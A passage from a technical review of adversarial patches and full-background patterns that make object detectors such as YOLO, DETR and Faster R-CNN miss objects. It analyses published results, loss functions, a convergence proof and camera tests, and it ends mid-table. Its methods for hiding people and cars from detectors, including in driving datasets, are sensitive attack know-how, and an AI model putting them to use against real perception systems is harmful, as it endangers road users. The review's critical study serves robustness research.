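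Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, independently tested a patch of this type on an indoor scene. They inserted it digitally at many positions and recorded YOLOv3's confidence in one object, a tennis racket. Phantom boxes elsewhere cannot lower that confidence, so it is a better measure of suppression than mAP. A patch near the racket suppressed its detection, but the effect disappeared once the patch was about 400 pixels from the racket's box. Patches 30% as wide as the image suppressed detection far more than patches 12% as wide. The results come from one scene, but they contradict the idea that such a patch works equally well from any position.

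### Hiding one category from the corner

Saha and colleagues designed their attack and its scoring to isolate missed objects. Their mask $m$ is 1 on a square in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the patch $p$ for a category $c$ solves

$$p_c = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{x} \sum_{j \in G_c(x)} -\log P_j\big(c \mid \text{object};\ (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p\big)$$

with every value of $p$ between 0 and 1. The set $G_c(x)$ contains the places in YOLOv2's output grid that match real objects of category $c$ in image $x$. Raising the sum lowers the probability of the right class at exactly those places. The objective gives no reward for false detections, on the patch or anywhere else. For a per-image patch the outer sum has a single image. For a universal patch it runs over all the training images.

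The patch measured 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, just under 6% of the area. It started black, and the program clipped the patch's pixel values to the valid range after each step. Training a patch for a single image ran for up to 250 steps and stopped early if the detector no longer reported the category. For the universal patches, the team split each category's images in half, trained on one half, and tested on the other. Training made 100 passes through its half, with 10 steps per image.

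Lowering class probability instead of objectness lets the attacker pick a category, whereas an attack on objectness affects every class because all classes share it. But lowering class probability may not hide the object, since the detector can still report it as another class. In the street photograph, the person's box had an objectness of 0.95 and a "person" probability of 0.96. If the patch cuts that probability to 0.10, the "person" score drops from 0.91 to about 0.10, and the detector no longer reports a person. Because YOLOv2's class probabilities sum to 1, the other classes now share the remaining 0.90. If "dog" receives a probability of 0.60, the detector reports a dog with a score of 0.57.

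Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, a paper on provable defences, argue that this distinction matters in practice because a self-driving car can still stop for an oncoming car that its detector has labelled a pedestrian, but may crash into one that its detector has missed. Saha and colleagues don't report in their main results how many objects vanished and how many only changed class. They did show that patches can cause relabelling. When they trained patches to turn every object into a chosen class, mAP on deliberately false labels rose from 0 to 18.6.

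They also attacked objectness directly, pushing it below the detector's confidence threshold of 0.005. Those per-image patches needed up to 2,000 steps instead of 250, and lowered mAP from 76.04 to 58.49, a drop of 17.5 points compared with 20.6 for the class attack. This smaller experiment is the team's best evidence that a patch in the corner can remove a detection altogether.

### Controls and scoring

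Three precautions make the main result easier to interpret. For each category, the team kept only images in which no object of that category overlapped the patch area, which left 1,286 of 2,097 images for "person". Before computing average precision, they discarded false detections that overlapped the patch. In the example with four people, this rule would have restored the score to 100% if all the false boxes had been on the patch, but would have left it at 50% in the case where two people were hidden. They also put untrained patches in the same place for comparison.

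| Patch in the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04 |
| White | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Trained for each image | 55.42 |

Neither untrained patch lowered the score, so the 20.6-point drop came from the trained pattern rather than from covering the corner.

One universal patch per category lowered mAP by the same amount on a different set of test images. It would be wrong to conclude that universality is free. The universal patches had far more training: with 68 training images, the one for aeroplanes took 68,000 steps. Smaller universal patches also did much worse than per-image ones:

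| Patch size | Share of image | mAP, per-image patches | mAP, universal patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
| 75 × 75 | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 × 100 | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

Enlarging the universal patch from 75 to 100 pixels increases its area by less than 80% but raises its effect from 4.6 points to 20.6. If the trend continues at all, a pattern that fills the background should have a much larger effect, though three patch sizes in one corner are limited evidence for extrapolation.

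The average also hides big differences between categories. Universal patches cut average precision from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes and from 87.6 to 42.1 for trains, but only from 77.4 to 77.1 for dining tables. For people, the category that matters most for safety, it fell from 75.4 to 65.2.

All these figures use a confidence threshold of 0.005, so a person whose score drops from 0.91 to 0.02 still counts as detected but ranks lower. A detector running at a threshold of 0.25 would not report that person, so mAP may understate how many objects an operator would miss.

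Saha and colleagues repeated the universal attack on KITTI, a set of images recorded from a moving car, using the same detector trained on PASCAL VOC. Average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The patch was in the top left corner, which suits this dataset because people and cars are usually lower in the picture. The method would not suit an attacker on a real street, because it keeps the patch at the same pixel position in every image, while a poster on a wall moves across the frame and grows as the car approaches. The attacker would also need a separate patch for each category. These results are also limited to YOLOv2, a detector from 2016.

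### Tests on newer detectors

Corner patches also work on DETR (2020), where they can be much smaller. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 × 64 patch near the top left corner of 100 COCO images, covering less than 0.64% of the area. They trained it to push every prediction towards DETR's "background" class, which makes it a hiding attack in the strict sense. The scoring ignored any detection or real object with more than half its box inside the patch.

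DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone fell from 54.4 mAP to 2.1, and with ResNet-50 it fell from 53.0 to 21.0. A patch this small can cover very little, so nearly all of the drop must come from its influence on other parts of the image. Much of the effect depended on the added loss term that draws attention to the patch. Without it, the same two detectors kept 31.8 and 34.9 mAP. The patch stayed in one position and the objective fits it to a single image, so the experiment shows that a distant patch can impair detection, but not that one patch would work across images.

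Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that this method had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with larger patches. Their attack trains the patch to change where each token reads from. In one version, one patch makes tokens read from a second patch, which contains the pattern that disrupts detection. Patches trained on 360 images and covering less than 0.4% of the picture reduced average precision to zero on 40 test images.

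That result is weaker evidence for background attacks than it looks. The team spread the patches evenly or randomly over the image without keeping them off the objects. They also did not describe a rule for removing false detections. Their formula adds unlimited noise and has no clipping step, so Lee and Kolter's objection to DPatch may also apply to it.

There is less evidence for recent one-stage detectors. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tested YOLOv5 with a patch whose effect changes when a trigger is present. The success rate fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as a separate trigger moved away from a stop sign, and the trigger had negligible influence beyond 30 centimetres. The paper suggests that limited variation in position during training and the detector's receptive field are likely causes. The trigger is only one part of that attack, so these distances may not hold for a patch that works alone.

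Other recent attacks place their patches closer to the object. Jayasundara and colleagues' LQA, an attack on detection transformers, puts its patch on the target. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) favours locations in regions that contain objects, because patches there tend to suppress detections more strongly. None of these studies repeats Saha and colleagues' full set of precautions on a current YOLO model, which were to keep the patch clear of every target, use an untrained patch as a control and remove false detections on the patch. A perturbation that covers the full background avoids the problem of distance, but it has to be trained to work with targets of many shapes and sizes.

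## Training one background to work on every image

To make one pattern work on many images, an attacker keeps a single array of pixel values and adjusts it slightly after each image or small batch. Over thousands of steps, adjustments that help on one image but hurt on the next cancel out. The changes that remain are those that lower the detector's scores on most images, as long as the images share something the pattern can exploit.

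### Directions that images share

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that they do, at least for image classifiers. Their program starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through the training images one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes the classifier's label for an image, the program moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change $\Delta v$ that would change the label, and updates

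$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(v + \Delta v)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ pulls the result back to the nearest array within the size limit. The program makes several passes through the images and stops once $v$ changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

The team trained on 10,000 images and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. On 50,000 new images, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the classifier. The rates on the training images were almost the same. For ResNet-152, the rate was 85.4% on the training images and 84.0% on the new ones. Even 500 training images, about one for every two classes, were enough for a perturbation to change more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) notes that Khrulkov and Oseledets later made perturbations using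 only 64 images.

A short calculation shows how little the images need to have in common. Give each of $N$ images a gradient of length 1, pointing in the direction that helps the attacker most on that image. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between the gradients of two different images, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A step along the average gradient then achieves, on average, this fraction of what a step of the same length tailored to each image would achieve:

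$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

The fraction is 1% for 10,000 unrelated gradients, but 20% if the gradients have an average cosine of 0.04. A background attacker can tolerate a weak shared direction more easily than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could, because a background pixel can change across its whole range instead of 4% of it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a small set of common directions. A random mixture of the 100 strongest directions changed 38% of labels on new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length drawn from all possible directions and 85% for the trained perturbation.

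A defender also can't block the attack by learning one universal perturbation, because there are many. Shuffling the training images produced a different perturbation each time, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two. The team then retrained one classifier on images containing ten of these perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the classifier's labels, down from 93.7%, and a second round of retraining did not help.

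### From classifiers to detectors

An attack on a detector may have to hide a dozen objects in one image, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. Li, Zhang and Huang (2021), in *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection*, adapted the classifier method to detectors with an algorithm called Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS). Teli and Oh (2021) describe the algorithm in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. For each training image, U-DOS uses gradient descent to find an addition to the shared perturbation that makes the detector report no objects. The original loss lowers the probabilities of the object classes and raises that of the "background" class. As in the classifier attack, a limit on the largest change to any pixel keeps the perturbation faint.

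U-DOS comes with two measures that track hiding more closely than mAP does. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a set confidence, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of detections per image. Despite their names, both measures fall as the detector becomes blinder. If every image has three detected objects and a perturbation hides two of them, the image-level figure stays at 100% while the instance-level figure falls from 3 to 1. Both measures include detections that match no real object, so phantom boxes count as objects the attack failed to hide.

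Teli and Oh tested a simplified version on Faster R-CNN, training a separate perturbation for each of five kinds of object that matter to a self-driving car. To avoid inflating the results, they discarded images in which the detector missed every object of the chosen kind before the attack. As the limit on pixel changes grew, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. At a strength too faint for viewers to notice, the attack succeeded in most images for every category except people. The detector had trained on 64,115 samples for "person" and 1,734 for "stop sign", which may explain part of the ranking. Teli and Oh took their images from the detector's training set and describe no separate test images, so the study is weak evidence that the perturbations work on new images.

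U-DOS also changes the objects' own pixels, so it isn't a background attack. A background attacker can't change those pixels, which carry the most direct evidence for the object, but can set all the others to any value.

### Putting the objects on top of the pattern

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) make that exchange in *Attack Anything*. They argue that earlier background attacks, including the one by Xu and colleagues, only slightly changed the detector's predictions and often lacked thorough tests. Their method cuts the objects out of each photograph along their outlines and lays them on a pattern $P$ as large as the image. In the mask notation for patches, $m$ is 0 on every object and 1 everywhere else, so $P$ replaces the entire background. A single $P$ has to work for all 80 categories in COCO, whereas Saha and colleagues needed a separate corner patch for each category.

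$P$ starts as random values. In each round of training, the program

1. varies the lighting and noise in $P$, to prepare it for a camera;
2. lays the objects from a batch of training images on it;
3. runs the detector on the composites;
4. computes a loss from the scores and sizes of the detected boxes, plus a term that keeps neighbouring pixels similar;
5. computes how the loss changes with each value of $P$, and updates $P$.

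An optional extra step trains alternate tiles of the pattern on different detectors, to help the attack transfer.

For the update, the team uses AMSGrad, a standard method for training neural networks. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss in round $t$. AMSGrad keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

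Both start at zero, so AMSGrad divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to correct for the low start. For the second average it then keeps the largest corrected value so far, $\hat v_t$. With $\hat m_t$ as the corrected first average, the update is

$$P_{t+1} = P_t - \alpha_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. In the first round, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so the fraction is +1 or −1 for practically every pixel value with a nonzero gradient. With the starting step size of 0.03 that Lian and colleagues used, each such value changes by 0.03, or about 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A distant pixel changes as much as one beside the object, even if its gradient is a thousand times smaller. This suits a background attack, which has to add up many weak contributions.

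In later rounds, pixel values change most when different images call for the same direction of change. If a value's gradient keeps the same sign from batch to batch, the first average stays large and the value keeps moving. If the sign flips each time, the first average stays near zero while the average of the squares does not, so the value hardly moves.

### Masking and dropout

When an object covers part of $P$, the detector's output doesn't depend on the covered values. For that image, the covered values get a gradient only from the loss term that keeps neighbouring values similar. Objects in the next image cover a different part of $P$.

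Lian and colleagues compare this to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units in each round so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Similarly, the attack cannot depend on any one spot in the background, because an object will eventually cover it. The pattern therefore has to be redundant, and an attacker also needs this redundancy when the target's shape and position are unknown.

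The comparison with dropout is inexact because dropout picks units at random, while objects cover central pixels more often than corners, as photographers tend to centre their subjects. The centre of $P$ therefore gets less training, although it lies closest to many targets. The comparison is also only an interpretation, since the team ran separate tests of the smoothness term and of training on two detectors, but none that isolates the masking.

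### What the losses reward

The main term of the loss is the objectness loss, the average score of everything the detector reports. The program averages first within each detected class and then over the classes:

$$L_{obj} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \bar{s}_k, \qquad \bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{i \in D_k} s_i$$

Here $K$ is the set of detected classes, $D_k$ the set of detections in class $k$, $s_i$ the score of detection $i$, and $\bar{s}_k$ the average score in class $k$. Suppose the detector reports two people, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and a dog with a score of 0.6. The average is 0.7 for "person" and 0.6 for "dog", so the loss is 0.65.

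Averaging by class gives the dog as much weight as both people together. Lowering the dog's score by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.05, while lowering one person's score by 0.1 reduces it by 0.025. In a picture of twenty people and a dog, each person would have a twentieth of the dog's weight, so training would put little pressure on any one person's score.

This loss does not use true labels, so a false box on the background raises it as much as a real detection does. Unlike DPatch, this attack gains nothing from false boxes, so a drop in mAP is better evidence that the detector is missing objects.

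The box loss has the same form, but it multiplies each score by the sum of the box's width and height, and it has a weight of 0.01 in the total loss. The attacker can reduce it by lowering the score or by shrinking the box. A box inside the true outline with half the outline's width and height has an IoU of 0.25, which counts as a miss in the mAP calculation even though the detector still reports an object there.

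How much this matters depends on the units, which Lian and colleagues don't state. If both people have boxes of 100 × 200 pixels and the dog's is 60 × 40, the box loss is 135 in pixels, or 1.35 after weighting, which is twice the objectness loss. If the boxes were measured as fractions of a 416-pixel image, the weighted loss would be about 0.003 and would hardly affect training.

### The convergence theorem

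Lian and colleagues also offer a proof that the training converges, which the abstract of their journal version says holds "under a set of mild but sufficient conditions". Let $f(P)$ be the long-run average loss for a pattern $P$, and $\nabla f(P)$ its gradient. The proof concerns the smallest expected squared gradient in the first $T$ rounds:

$$E(T) = \min_{t \le T} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla f(P_t) \rVert^2\big]$$

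The stated criterion for convergence is that $E(T)/T$ tends to 0, but any algorithm meets it under the theorem's assumptions. One of them is that the gradient's length never exceeds some number $G$, so $E(T)$ is at most $G^2$. $E(T)/T$ is then at most $G^2/T$, which tends to 0 even if the program leaves $P$ as random noise forever.

The useful part is the bound on $E(T)$ itself:

$$E(T) \le \frac{A + B\,(\alpha_1^2 + \dots + \alpha_T^2)}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_T}$$

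The constants $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $T$. If the step size shrinks as $\alpha_t = \alpha/\sqrt{t}$, the numerator's sum grows like $\log T$ and the denominator's like $\sqrt{T}$, so $E(T)$ falls at least as fast as a multiple of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. That ratio is 0.46 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000. But the constants may be very large. They contain sums over every value in the pattern, about half a million for a 416 × 416 image, and they grow as the smallest gradient in the first round shrinks. If a pixel starts behind an object in every image of the first batch, its gradient comes only from the smoothness term and could be tiny.

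Even with small constants, the bound would guarantee only that training comes close to a stationary point in some round, meaning that small changes to the pattern barely affect the loss. The detector may miss every object at such a point, but it may also still find them all. For example, the logistic function that produces an objectness score $s$ has a slope of $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.001 at a score of 0.999. The gradient can therefore also be very small for a background on which the detector is almost certain of every object. The bound also applies to the best round, while the algorithm returns the pattern from the last one.

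### Where the proof and the procedure differ

The proof requires a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient exists everywhere and changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in $P$. The objectness loss is not smooth because it averages only over detected objects. Suppose the detector discards boxes scoring below 0.25 in the earlier example, where the two people score 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.70. While the dog scores 0.26, the loss is (0.70 + 0.26)/2 = 0.48. When the dog's score falls to 0.24, "dog" drops out of the average and the loss jumps to 0.70, just as the attack hides the dog.

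The jump doesn't stop the training, since the gradient just before it still points towards a lower score for the dog. But once the dog is out of the average, nothing pushes its score lower. The score may settle just under the threshold, where a detector set to a lower threshold would find the dog again. Many detectors also contain functions with kinks, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Proofs about ordinary network training often leave out these kinks, and that training usually works anyway.

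Lian and colleagues require every value of $P$ to lie between 0 and 1, but neither their published algorithm nor the update in the proof enforces this. At 0.03 per round, a value that starts at mid-grey and keeps moving in the same direction leaves the valid range after 17 rounds. Lee and Kolter objected that DPatch's training could use impossibly bright pixels. Lian and colleagues' released code may well clip the values, and their tests on a screen show that patterns with displayable values can work.

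If the program does clip, however, the proof covers a different algorithm. Suppose a pixel is already pure white and a brighter value would lower the loss further. Clipping keeps the pixel at white, but the gradient there is not zero. The squared gradient in the theorem could then stay large forever, even at the best possible background.

The step size is a smaller discrepancy. The stated rate requires steps that shrink with $1/\sqrt{t}$, but the team reports only the starting value for the experiments. With a constant step size, the bound would level off above zero. For these runs, the team's plots of the loss stabilizing during training are better evidence of convergence than the theorem.

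### Results on COCO

Lian and colleagues trained the backgrounds on COCO's training set for up to 50 passes and tested them on its validation set, so the results measure how well the backgrounds work on new images. They scored 19 detectors on the original images and on the same objects against random noise and against the trained background. The table shows seven detectors, each attacked with a pattern trained on that detector. YOLOv5n is the smallest YOLOv5 model and YOLOv5x the largest. The last column shows how much of the total drop random noise alone causes.

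| Detector | mAP, original images | mAP, random noise | mAP, trained background | Part of drop due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.360 | 29% |
| YOLOv5n | 0.457 | 0.446 | 0.209 | 4% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.246 | 30% |
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 | 22% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.594 | 0.480 | 0.385 | 55% |
| RetinaNet | 0.556 | 0.454 | 0.368 | 54% |
| TOOD | 0.619 | 0.530 | 0.463 | 57% |

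These are mAP values at an IoU of 0.5. The trained background lowers YOLOv5x's mAP by 0.428. Noise alone lowers it by 0.096, or 22% of that drop, and the training accounts for the other 0.332, a large effect for one fixed pattern across 80 kinds of object. A class's average precision cannot exceed its recall, so the detector must still find at least about 26% of the objects, averaged over the classes.

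Lian and colleagues report a 62.1% decrease for YOLOv5x, measured from the original images. The decrease is 56% when measured from the noise images. The baseline matters more for TOOD, where the decrease is 25% from the original images but only 13% from the noise images.

The table also shows that training the background lowers mAP by 0.21 to 0.33 more than noise does for the six YOLO models, but by only 0.07 to 0.11 more for the ten others with complete figures. The team doesn't explain this gap. Its loss is based on objectness, which these YOLO models output separately and most of the others don't, so the attack may suit YOLO better. If so, a loss written for the other detectors might lower their mAP further.

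The effect of noise also depends on how accurately the scoring requires boxes to be placed. When Lian and colleagues averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, YOLOv5x scored 0.507 on the original images, 0.506 on noise and 0.206 on the trained background. By this measure, replacing the background with noise barely changed the score, and nearly all of the drop came from the training. YOLOv5n's score rose on noise, from 0.280 to 0.312. A plausible reason is that an object cut out and laid on noise has an unusually clear outline. The detector may miss more objects but draw tighter boxes around those it finds, and tighter boxes score higher on this measure.

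Random noise is a reasonable but imperfect control because each noise pixel is independent of its neighbours, while the smoothness term gives the trained pattern larger patches of similar colour. An untrained pattern with patches of the same size would show more precisely how much of the drop comes from training.

### The apparent floor and the objects that stay visible

The team noticed that mAP stopped falling at about 0.250 in several experiments, or about 0.160 by the stricter measure. These figures match the results for one detector, SSD, whose mAP was between 0.24 and 0.26 whichever of the 19 detectors the team used to train the background. The 0.250 level isn't a general limit, since YOLOv5n's mAP fell to 0.209.

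For SSD, most of the drop comes from replacing the background, whatever replaces it. By the stricter measure, SSD scored 0.213 on the original images, 0.173 with noise as the background and 0.164 with the background trained against it. Noise alone therefore accounts for 0.040 of the 0.049 lost. SSD seems to miss the objects it needs familiar surroundings to detect and still find the rest, regardless of the pattern.

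Lian and colleagues looked through individual images for an explanation and found that the objects that stayed visible were mostly surrounded by other objects. Their examples include a mobile phone in front of people, passengers inside a bus, and items scattered across a table. The pixels around the phone belong to a person, and the attacker can't change them because the mask preserves every object.

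Under the equal-weights model of a receptive field, the attacker controls pixels that account for about 80% of the influence on the central cell of an isolated 100 × 100 pixel object. If other objects fill the surrounding 200 × 200 square, that share falls to about 40%, and the pixels the attacker loses are the most influential ones. The neighbouring objects may also help the detector directly. For example, a bus may help it detect a person because the two often appear together in its training images. When the neighbours belong to the same class, as in a crowd, the objectness loss gives each of them only a small weight.

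This explanation rests on selected examples, not a count. The team could test it by grouping the validation objects according to how much of their immediate surroundings the pattern covers, then comparing the share missed in each group. If the explanation is right, mAP on COCO understates the risk that a detector will miss an isolated object. Lian and colleagues' first camera tests used such an object, a single bottle in front of a screen.

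## Making the background work in front of a camera

In the COCO tests, the detector received every background pixel exactly as the training program had computed it. Displaying or printing the pattern and filming it changes those values. Screens and printers reproduce only some colours, room light and exposure shift the brightness, the lens blurs fine detail, and the pattern's apparent size and shape depend on the camera's position. The attacker doesn't know these changes in advance, so the pattern has to work under many possible changes.

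### What a photograph changes

A loss of contrast weakens the attack in proportion. In the earlier example, each background value moved 0.5 away from mid-grey, and together they lowered the logit of the person's box from 2.94 to −1.65. If the screen looks washed out in the photograph, so that each value is only 0.25 from mid-grey, the logit falls by 2.3 instead of 4.6, to 0.64, by the same approximation. The objectness is then 0.65, so the detector still finds the person at a threshold of 0.5.

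Blur can reverse the effect. Suppose the blur replaces every pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours, and the pattern alternates between black (0) and white (1). A white pixel has two black neighbours, so it becomes 1/3, while a black pixel becomes 2/3. The contrast drops to a third, and the pixels that training made bright are now darker than their neighbours, so the pattern raises the score slightly instead of lowering it. A smooth wave that repeats every 12 pixels keeps 91% of its contrast under the same blur.

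Distance and viewing angle can also erase fine detail because they shrink the pattern in the image. When the camera moves twice as far away, each of its pixels covers twice the width of the pattern. A flat sheet viewed from 60 degrees to the side appears about half as wide. Even a one-pixel shift of the black-and-white alternation turns every white pixel black.

### Training on random transformations

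The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), imitates these changes during training. In each round, the program applies a random transformation $\tau$ to the pattern before laying the objects on top. It searches for the pattern with the lowest average loss over images $x$ and transformations:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \tau(P)\big)\Big]$$

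Here $L$ is the loss computed from the detector's output on the composite image. If a fine detail helps only when the pattern is exactly in place, its gradient changes sign from one shift to the next and averages out. Broad shapes keep roughly the same effect under small shifts, so training strengthens them.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured which transformations help most. They studied patches on the surfaces of objects and ran the comparison on image classifiers, so their figures do not apply directly to background attacks on object detectors. Their default settings, which include eight random versions of the patch in each training step, still show the kind of range an attacker might use.

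| Change in the photograph | How training imitates it |
|---|---|
| Light, exposure and colour | Multiply colour, brightness and contrast by 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Camera distance | Scale the patch by a factor of 0.7 to 1.25 |
| Camera position and tilt | Rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to 12 pixels, distort the perspective |
| Blur and sensor noise | Blur the image and add noise of up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale |
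| Resolution and compression | Cut the resolution to as little as 60%, compress at JPEG quality 30 to 100 |

Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect once the view changed. Patches trained with geometric transformations alone did nearly as well as those trained with the full set when the viewing angle varied, but the full set worked better as distance varied. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression had success rates near zero in most views, probably because their position, size and angle never changed during training, so they could still depend on exact alignment. Training with wider ranges, including rotations of up to 30 degrees, and sixteen versions per step did not consistently improve the results further.

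Lian and colleagues mention training with changes in lighting and physical noise, but not with changes in the pattern's size or tilt. Laying many different objects on the pattern also varies which part of it surrounds each target. Changes in size and tilt may not matter for a screen that faces the camera and fills its view, but the AdvScene results suggest that they would matter for a poster on a side wall.

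### Keeping neighbouring pixels similar

The loss itself can also discourage fine detail. Total variation adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{(u,v)} (p_u - p_v)^2$$

Here $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the values of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum includes every horizontal or vertical pair once. A row of 0, 1, 0, 1 adds 3 to the sum, while a row of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 covers the same range but adds only 1/3, because squaring gives more weight to one large jump than to several small ones.

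Lian and colleagues give this term a weight of 9 in the total loss. For a random 416 × 416 colour pattern, the sum as printed would be about 173,000, or 1.6 million after weighting, while the objectness loss is at most 1. Training would then produce an almost plain colour, so the code probably divides the sum by the number of values. The weighted term would then start at about 3, which still strongly favours a smooth pattern.

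Training alternate tiles on different detectors creates a further problem, because neighbouring tiles need not match at their edges. Lian and colleagues found that ordinary total variation left a visible grid in these patterns. They therefore multiply each squared difference by a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the nearest seam, measured in pixels. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight is

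$$w(d) = \begin{cases} \delta & d = 0 \\ \delta / d & 0 < d < \delta \\ 1 & d \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ is 4, for example, the weight is 4 at the seam and one pixel from it, 2 at two pixels, about 1.3 at three, and 1 everywhere else. A jump at the seam is then penalized four times as heavily as the same jump in the middle of a tile.

### The bidirectional term

With this weighting, the team still got patterns that were only half smooth, and concluded that the loss had a direction. The final version, which they call bidirectional, adds each difference a second time in reverse order. They report that it made the whole pattern smooth. But $(a-b)^2 = (b-a)^2$, so the printed formula is exactly twice the one-directional formula:

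$$L_{abtv} = 2\,L_{atv}$$

The one-directional formula already moves both pixels of a pair toward each other. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2, the gradient of $(a-b)^2$ is 1.2 for $a$ and −1.2 for $b$, so gradient descent lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by the same amount. Adding the reversed difference only doubles both gradients.

The formula alone therefore can't explain the reported visual difference, but the doubled weight might. It has the same effect as raising the smoothness term's weight from 9 to 18 while leaving the weights of the object-hiding losses unchanged. Training with the one-directional term at a weight of 18 would test whether the doubled weight fully explains the difference.

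The code may also differ from the formula. If it treats one pixel of each pair as a constant when computing the gradient, each difference changes only the other pixel, and adding the reversed difference would smooth in both directions. The code may instead give the reversed difference the other pixel's seam weight, which would change how the smoothing is distributed across a seam. Until someone tests these possibilities, the safest reading is that stronger smoothing helped, not that smoothing needs two directions.

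### Real objects on a background image

Xu and colleagues tested a universal background with real objects in 2022. They placed the objects on a single image designed to work against several classes at once. Over distances from 15 to 60 centimetres and angles from −90 to 90 degrees, the attack succeeded on average 74.9% of the time against YOLOv3 and 67.8% against Faster R-CNN.

At these tabletop distances, a poster-sized sheet can fill the picture. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a strip about 17 centimetres wide from 15 centimetres away and 69 centimetres wide from 60 centimetres away. The averages also cover a wide range of angles, and an attack can succeed almost always from some angles and rarely from others.

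Lian and colleagues suggest that earlier background attacks may work partly because their backgrounds are unlike anything in the detector's training data. If so, an untrained but equally strange image would hide some of the same objects. Their camera tests include such a comparison, and the untrained image had a large effect on Faster R-CNN.

### A bottle in front of an LED screen

Lian and colleagues displayed their patterns on an LED screen, put a bottle of cola in front of it, filmed the scene and ran the detectors on the video. The table gives detection rates at a confidence threshold of 0.25 for seven detectors, each attacked with a pattern trained on that detector. ATSS is another one-stage detector, and the Swin Transformer detector uses an attention-based network to compute its features.

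| Detector | Clean video | Random noise | Trained background | Extra drop from training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.994 | 0.413 | 0.203 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.000 | 0.433 | 0.138 | 29.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0.045 | 42.2 |
| YOLOv5l | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.057 | 75.0 |
| YOLOv5x | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.000 | 85.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.003 | 92.4 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 95.0 |

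Random noise on the screen alone cut Faster R-CNN's detection rate from 1.000 to 0.433, so training the background accounts for only about a third of the total drop. The Swin Transformer detector found the bottle in almost every frame against noise but in only 4% of frames against the trained background. This result and those for the YOLOv5 models are much better evidence than Faster R-CNN's that training produced the effect.

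Random noise is a weaker control in front of a camera than in an image file, because blur averages its independent pixels towards grey. Averaging over a 3 × 3 block cuts the spread of the values to a third. The trained pattern keeps more of its contrast because it is smooth, so an untrained pattern of equal smoothness might hide the bottle more often than the noise did.

Light from an LED screen can change how the bottle looks on camera. A bright screen behind the bottle can cause the camera to reduce its exposure, which darkens the bottle. The screen's light can also reflect off the bottle or pass through its transparent parts. In the COCO tests, the mask kept every target pixel unchanged, but a real screen may change some of them. The noise screen controls for these effects only if its average brightness and colour match those of the trained pattern. A plain screen with the same brightness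 and colour would help separate the effect of the light from that of the pattern.

The videos appear to be short. Every detection rate the team reports for the noise background is a multiple of 1/150, after rounding, which suggests a clip of about 150 frames, or five seconds at 30 frames per second. A rate of 0.000 therefore means that the detector missed the bottle throughout one short recording. This is weaker evidence than 150 independent successes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

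### What smoothing contributed

The team also compared backgrounds trained with and without the smoothness term, using the bottle and YOLOv5, their default detector:

| Confidence threshold | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
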